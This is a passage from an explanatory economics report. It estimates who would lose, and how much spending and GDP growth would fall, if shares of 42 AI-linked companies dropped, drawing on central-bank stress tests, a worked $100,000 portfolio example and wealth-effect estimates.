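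For a fund with assets *A* that promises *L* times the index's daily return *r*, the required trade is

*L* × (*L* − 1) × *A* × *r*

With *L* = 3, *A* = $100 million and *r* = −10%, this gives −$60 million, which means the fund has to sell. A fund that targets twice the return has to sell only $20 million. When the index rises, *r* is positive and the fund has to buy.

The funds' selling affects prices most when many of them hold the same few shares and other investors are buying less. It can't explain a fall that lasts for months, because it depends on each day's move and stops when prices stop falling. Investors who put new money into the funds after a bad day reduce the selling, because the funds then have to buy.

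Hedge funds and people who borrow to buy shares can also be forced to sell, because their lenders ask for more collateral when their shares fall. Stan reports an IMF estimate that hedge funds' share positions plus margin loans, which investors take out to buy shares, equal about 15% of advanced economies' yearly output. That overstates how much these investors would have to sell in an AI slump, because it includes all kinds of shares and counts hedge funds' bets against shares as well as their purchases. The Bank of England reported that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had recently contributed to a rise in French government bond yields.

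### Official stress tests

The IMF became more worried about AI during 2026. In April it thought a sharp slowdown in AI investment would put pressure on company valuations but have a fairly limited effect on financial stability. By October it listed a fall in AI-related shares and debt as one of the three main dangers to markets, along with rising government bond yields and cyberattacks.

In its October economic forecast, the IMF assumes that the boom in AI demand will moderate but still expects the American economy to grow 2.3% in 2027, according to Kurtenbach (2026) in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*. The danger it describes is a sudden loss of confidence. In *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026), the IMF put the value of American shares at 226% of yearly output, compared with 132% in 2001. At those levels, a 26% fall in the American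 market would wipe out about as much value relative to the economy as a 45% fall would have done in 2001.

The IMF has also tested how banks would cope with a severe shock. Vamvakidis and Wu report that most would remain sound, but banks with 22% of the world's banking assets would end up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. The test covers a general economic crisis, not an AI slump specifically.

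The ECB has modelled a scenario in which disappointing AI revenue causes losses on private credit, which is lending by investment funds instead of banks. Pension funds lose 5%-6% of total assets and insurers lose about 4%, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026), a secondary account from May. If these figures are right, the losses would be painful but bearable for most such institutions. The estimates depend on how much AI-related lending the ECB could identify, and private credit is among the least transparent parts of the financial system.

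In November the ECB concluded that euro-area banks had no material direct exposure to a fall in AI-related assets. It worried more about banks' links to investment funds, insurers and other non-banks. Xinhua's *ECB warns of looming risks from AI valuations, sovereigns, geopolitics* (2026) reports that the ECB also warned of "extreme market concentration" in American technology companies. According to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026), the ECB saw the wave of large share listings as a possible sign that the boom was in a late stage.

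The Bank of England was still deciding in October whether to stress test AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In its November report, the Bank found the British financial system resilient so far. But it described AI financing as increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", and thought this made trouble in one market more likely to spread to others.

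The Federal Reserve tests large American banks every year against a severe recession, whatever its cause. Its 2025 test assumed that share prices would fall by 50% and unemployment would reach 10%, and all 22 banks stayed above their minimum capital requirements. If the 42 companies' shares halved and nothing else moved, the index would fall by 26%, just over half the fall in the test, so large American banks could probably survive it. The test doesn't measure losses to shareholders, pension funds or private lenders.

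## Who is exposed, and how can exposure be measured?

Anyone who saves through an S&P 500 index fund has about half of that money in the 42 companies. People who own no shares are exposed too, because rising share prices support consumer spending, and data-centre construction adds to economic growth. Economists disagree about the size of both effects, sometimes by a factor of three or more.

### A $100,000 retirement portfolio

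People who save through an index fund become more exposed to the 42 companies as the companies' weight in the index rises, even if they do nothing. Based on the estimates in Cembalest's January table, an index fund had 33% of its money in the 42 companies in November 2022 and 53% three years later.

Savers can measure their exposure across several funds by multiplying the amount in each fund by the fraction of that fund invested in the basket, then adding the results. For example, a saver might have $60,000 in an S&P 500 fund, $15,000 in a technology fund and $25,000 in a bond fund. Technology funds usually hold a lot of Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft and Broadcom, but also companies outside the basket, such as Cisco and Applied Materials. The table assumes that 85% of this saver's technology fund is in the basket.

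| Fund | Amount | Share in the 42 | Held in the 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index fund | $60,000 | 50% | $30,000 |
| Technology fund | $15,000 | 85% | $12,750 |
| Bond fund | $25,000 | 0% | $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | 43% | $42,750 |

The technology fund is 15% of the portfolio but accounts for 30% of the exposure. If the 42 companies' share prices halved and nothing else moved, the saver would lose about $21,400.

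The bond fund owns no shares, but it may lend to the same companies. If corporate bonds made up a quarter of the fund and the hyperscalers had issued a tenth of those, the saver would also be lending $625 to AI companies. That estimate is probably too high, because the IMF's figure of a tenth covers only new bonds, and older ones come from a wider range of companies.

### What fund names hide

A fund's name is a poor guide to how much it invests in AI companies. These rough estimates assume that the 42 AI companies make up half of the S&P 500, that the S&P 500 makes up 80% of the American market, and that American shares make up 60% of the world market.

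| Type of fund | Share in the 42 companies |
|---|---|
| S&P 500 | 50% |
| Whole American market | 40% |
| World | 24% |
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 | 8% |

A world fund's total exposure to AI is higher than 24%, because it also owns foreign suppliers such as TSMC, Samsung and ASML.

A fund's sector name can be a poor guide to its AI exposure. A fund that tracks the information technology sector leaves out Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, while a utilities fund may own Vistra and an industrial fund may own GE Vernova. Chase's *Is it all one big AI trade?* (2026) found that 40% of the 148 companies in five AI baskets were outside the technology sector.

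Chase also warns that savers often own several American funds with the same largest holdings. A simple measure of the overlap between two funds is the sum of the smaller of their two weights for each company. If one fund has 9% in Nvidia and 6% in Microsoft, and another has 15% and 4%, those two companies contribute 9 + 4 = 13 percentage points of overlap. However, this measure misses risks that different companies share. A fund that owned only Nvidia and a fund that owned only TSMC would have no overlap, but both would lose value if orders for AI chips fell.

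For large investors, Cembalest and colleagues rank asset classes by "AI intensity". American shares, venture capital and growth equity (stakes in fast-growing private companies) have the most concentrated and volatile exposure. Private equity, private credit and infrastructure funds rank in the middle because their managers can be more selective. Core bonds and core real estate, the safer, steadier parts of those markets, are the most defensive.

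The middle group is the hardest to judge. One infrastructure fund may own toll roads and another data centres. Private funds also look less volatile than they are, because their managers typically value holdings every few months instead of every day. J.P. Morgan Asset Management also has a commercial interest, since it manages such funds and advises clients to choose active managers.

### What it costs to reduce exposure

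The saver in the example could reduce the $42,750 by moving $20,000 out of the S&P 500 fund. The table compares three places to put that money.

| Moved to | Held in the 42 afterwards | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weighted S&P 500 fund | $34,430 | higher fees, more trading, lower returns when the largest companies lead |
| Foreign share fund | $32,750 | currency risk, possibly lower profits, some foreign AI suppliers |
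| Bond fund | $32,750 | probably lower long-run returns, losses when interest rates rise |

An equal-weighted fund puts the same amount into each company, then regularly sells some of the shares that have risen and buys more of those that have lagged. Such funds typically charge about 0.2% a year, while the cheapest ordinary index funds charge less than 0.05%. On $20,000, that is about $40 a year compared with $10 or less, so the fee matters much less than the difference in returns. Between November 2022 and December 2025, $20,000 in the companies outside the basket would have grown to about $25,200, compared with about $33,800 in the whole index. An equal-weighted fund still holds a small amount of the 42 AI companies, so it would probably have ended somewhat above $25,200.

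The pattern reversed in 2026. By late July, the average share had risen more than the weighted index, according to Chase. Other sectors had also held up better, on average, when chip shares were falling. This is encouraging for anyone diversifying within the American market, but the evidence covers only a few months, during which conflict in the Middle East made energy the best-performing sector.

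Foreign shares add exchange-rate risk. If they rise 10% in their own currency and that currency falls 10% against the dollar, an American investor loses 1% (1.10 × 0.90 = 0.99). Investors who left the American market have also missed good returns in the past. Cembalest notes that the United States ranks third for inflation-adjusted share returns since 1900 in a database of countries. American shares had also beaten foreign ones since May 2025, when many investors were discussing whether to "Sell America".

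Bonds reduce overall exposure to shares the most, but investors give up any extra return that shares earn. If bonds return 5% a year, $20,000 grows to about $32,600 in ten years. Shares would produce $3,200 more if they returned 6% a year and $14,800 more if they returned 9%. The 6% return is close to what Haghani and White expected in February. Bond prices also fall when interest rates rise. A one-point rise would cut the value of a typical fund by about 6%, and it would take more than a year's interest to make up the loss.

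Investors who sell a fund outside a retirement account may also owe tax on its gains, which makes any of the three moves more expensive for those who bought years ago.

### Who owns the shares?

American households owned a record $74 trillion of shares in the second quarter of 2026, up from $63 trillion one quarter earlier, according to *AI wealth effect* (Peck and Phillips, 2026). The total includes shares held through investment funds and defined-contribution pensions, such as 401(k) plans. If households hold roughly the same mix of shares as the whole American market, about $30 trillion of that total is in the 42 companies.

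The richest 1% hold 51% of shares and investment funds, and the poorer half of the population holds less than 1%. These percentages exclude workplace pension accounts, which more people have, so they somewhat overstate how unequal ownership is. People who could afford it would still bear most of the direct loss from a fall in AI shares.

Losses can be more serious for less wealthy people who are about to retire. Workers bear the whole loss in a defined-contribution plan, while in a traditional pension that promises a fixed income, the employer (or the taxpayer, for public pensions) has to make up a shortfall first. Using data from more than 20 million JPMorgan Chase bank accounts, Peck and Phillips report that the proportion of people making net withdrawals from investment accounts has doubled since 2019, with higher-income people aged 65 and over leading the increase. People who sell shares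 to cover living expenses during a slump have fewer left when prices recover.

Foreign investors are exposed too. They held roughly $20 trillion of American shares in early 2026, according to Cembalest. Their holdings rose even after he adjusted the earlier figures for changes in share prices, which suggests that foreigners have been buying more shares as well as gaining from higher prices.

### How share prices affect spending

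People tend to spend more when their shares rise. Economists call this the wealth effect and usually measure it in cents of extra yearly spending per dollar of extra wealth.

In October 2025, JPMorgan economists Abiel Reinhart and Michael Feroli estimated that 30 AI-linked stocks had added $5.2 trillion to American households' wealth in a year. Axios' *JPMorgan* (2025) reports that they expected this to raise yearly spending by $180 billion, or 0.9%. That implies about 3.5 cents of extra yearly spending for each dollar of added wealth (180 / 5,200).

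Reinhart and Feroli thought gains in AI shares probably explained only a minority of the growth in spending. The effect could be larger if enthusiasm for AI was also lifting other shares or house prices, or smaller if most of the gains went to rich households, which spend less of each extra dollar, as Sherwood News reports.

Newer estimates attribute more of the growth in spending to shares. Bigot and Espic of the Banque de France calculate that rising share wealth produced about half of the 2% growth in American consumption in 2025, using an effect of 2.7 cents of spending per dollar of share wealth. The economist Menzie Chinn cites their work in Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026). Their estimate of one percentage point is close to JPMorgan's 0.9%, though theirs covers all shares, not only AI ones. JPMorgan's figure comes to about a sixth of spending growth, mainly because JPMorgan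 divided by growth of 5.6%, which includes inflation, while Bigot and Espic divided by growth after inflation.

Economists disagree more about how many cents people spend from each extra dollar of share wealth. Dean Baker's *Mysteries of the AI Bubble* (2026) uses the conventional 3 cents. Jason Furman, who chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, argues that it has been only about 1 cent since the pandemic. If it were still 3 cents, the huge rise in share wealth should have made consumption an unusually large part of the economy, and it hasn't.

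Baker suggests that the extra spending may have gone into housing. When a family uses its gains to buy a more expensive home, the national accounts record an investment, even if the family thinks of it as spending. If he is right, a fall in share prices would hurt housing as well as shops and restaurants. His explanation is plausible, but it needs evidence that people with large share gains spent more on homes.

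Some of the disagreement comes from different readings of the same study. Econbrowser's *Equities Held by Households, 2000 and Now* (2026) cites a 2025 Federal Reserve study as estimating that the effect fell from 3.4 cents in 2000 to 2.6 cents in 2019 because wealth became more concentrated. Peck and Phillips cite the same study for an effect of "about a penny".

A smaller effect per dollar can still produce a larger total effect, because households' shares are now worth much more. This may be why Mitra and Rapach (2026), in *Downside Risk to the Stock Market and Consumption*, find that spending has come to respond more strongly to the stock market over time. They examine falls of 25%, 35% and 50% in the S&P 500 and project large declines in consumption. The next table shows the effects of the same falls under three estimates of the wealth effect, assuming that households' $74 trillion of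 shares falls as much as the index. The percentages are relative to the $22.5 trillion that Americans spend in a year.

| Fall in shares | Households' loss | Less spending at 1 cent | At 2.6 cents | At 3.5 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $18.5 trillion | $185 billion (0.8%) | $481 billion (2.1%) | $648 billion (2.9%) |
| 35% | $25.9 trillion | $259 billion (1.2%) | $673 billion (3.0%) | $907 billion (4.0%) |
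| 50% | $37.0 trillion | $370 billion (1.6%) | $962 billion (4.3%) | $1,295 billion (5.8%) |

The reduction would happen gradually, because people take time to adjust their spending. Smaller falls in share prices would reduce spending much less. American shares lost about $3 trillion in roughly a week around the start of November 2026. At 2.6 cents for each dollar lost, that would reduce yearly spending by about $80 billion, or less than 0.4%. By the middle of the month, the S&P 500 was about 5% below its recent high, according to Marketplace's *A falling stock market could put a dent in consumer spending* (2026).

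The wealth effect also exposes people who own no shares. If wealthy households eat out less and travel less, restaurants and hotels need fewer workers. Mark Zandi of Moody's made a similar argument in Pringle (2026), *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy*, stressing how much the economy depends on well-to-do consumers and how much they depend on share prices.

### Why imports change the growth figures

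Gross domestic product (GDP) measures what a country produces. Statisticians estimate it by adding spending on consumption, investment, government services and exports, then subtracting imports, because the spending totals include goods from abroad.

Suppose US GDP and a company's spending on data centres rise in the same year, GDP by $200 and the spending by $100. The company spends $75 on imported servers and $25 on local builders. Americans produced only $25 of what it bought, so the spending directly accounts for an eighth of GDP growth. Including the imports would overstate that share as half. If the company cancelled the project, US output would fall by $25 directly, and foreign suppliers would lose $75 in sales.

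*Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), a Federal Reserve study, shows that imports equaled almost 100% of American spending on high-tech equipment in 2025, or about 60% after subtracting exports. Many servers come from Mexico and Vietnam, so factory workers there are also exposed to a cut in American spending.

### How much of America's growth comes from AI?

J.P. Morgan Asset Management wrote in 2025 that AI-related capital spending had added 1.1 percentage points to growth, "outpacing the US consumer". In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) quote this figure and then subtract imported technology, which reduces the contribution of technology investment to about 0.3 points in the first quarter of 2025, 0.6 in the second and 0.2 in the third. Consumers contributed more in each quarter, at 0.4, 1.7 and 2.4 points.

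The best-known high estimate comes from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Patro and Rubinton, 2026) attributes 39% of GDP growth in the first nine months of 2025 to spending in categories that include software, research and data centres. Some of this spending has nothing to do with AI, and the 39% counts it before subtracting imports. EconoFact reports the figure as if it covered the whole year.

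Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, use a more complete method. They add up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computers to GDP growth, then subtract net imports of computers and parts. A category's contribution is roughly its share of GDP times its growth rate, so investment that makes up 1% of GDP and grows at an annual rate of 60% adds 0.6 percentage points. They acknowledge that their categories include ordinary office computers and power lines but leave out networking equipment. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports their results for two recent quarters.

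| Source | Period | Before subtracting imports | After subtracting imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| J.P. Morgan, from Carpinelli and colleagues | first half of 2025 | 1.1 points | |
| Patro and Rubinton | first nine months of 2025 | 39% of growth | |
| Carpinelli and colleagues | first nine months of 2025 | | about 20% of growth |
| The research firm MRB, from EconoFact | 2025 | | 20%-25% of growth |
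| Goldman Sachs, from EconoFact | 2025 | | negligible |
| Soto and colleagues, from Axios | fourth quarter of 2025 | 0.75 points | 0.14 points |
| Soto and colleagues, from Axios | first quarter of 2026 | 1.18 points | 0.73 points |

The most reasonable estimate is that AI contributed 20% to 25% of US economic growth in 2025, but its share varies widely from quarter to quarter. In early 2026 it was about a third of the 2.1% growth rate, even after subtracting imports. In the third quarter of 2025, AI-related investment and imports roughly cancelled out, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Growth that quarter was still strong, at 4.3% after revisions, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026).

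Goldman calls AI investment's contribution to 2025 growth "negligible", which is probably too low. Morningstar's *5 myths about AI's economic impact, and what the data actually shows* puts it at 0.4 percentage points, or 0.6 after correcting for equipment that official statistics undercount. According to the article, the zero estimate leaves out buildings, equipment other than computers, and AI services that count as investment.

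When Nvidia sells a chip made in Taiwan, part of the price pays for design work done in California. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that national accounts may also understate this American income if they don't fully record it as an export of services. Nvidia's profit still counts in full in the S&P 500, so AI can dominate the index's profit growth while adding much less to measured GDP.

Economists at Pantheon, a research firm, calculated that AI investment and the wealth effect together supplied about a third of growth in late 2025, as Fortune (2026) reported. AI investment supplied nearly a fifth of growth, and the rest of that third came from the wealth effect of a $3.8 trillion rise in households' holdings of the Magnificent Seven.

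### Could the end of the boom cause a recession?

Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, uses the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate the boom's effect on the economy. By the third quarter of 2026, data-centre spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but imports supplied about one percentage point of that. The construction boom alone had raised GDP by about 0.3%, and construction and the stock market boom together had raised it by about 0.6%.

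If both booms ended, the model predicts that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. That slowdown would be far short of a recession. The Federal Reserve would probably cut interest rates, which would help housing and other investment that high rates have been holding back. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023-24 to 16.1%, so it has some room to recover.

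Baker expects much worse. He calculates that a 30% fall in the market would destroy about $24 trillion of share wealth and, if spending falls by 3 cents for each dollar lost, cut yearly spending by $720 billion, or a little over 2% of GDP. He thinks this, together with a collapse in AI investment, would almost certainly cause a recession. At Furman's figure of 1 cent, the same fall in the market would cut yearly spending by $240 billion.

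Chinn's view is closer to Furman's. He writes that if shares simply failed to recover from their early November losses, consumption would grow more slowly but GDP would probably keep growing. But he adds that a disorderly fall in markets could make people and companies uncertain enough to cut their spending further, whatever had happened to their own wealth.
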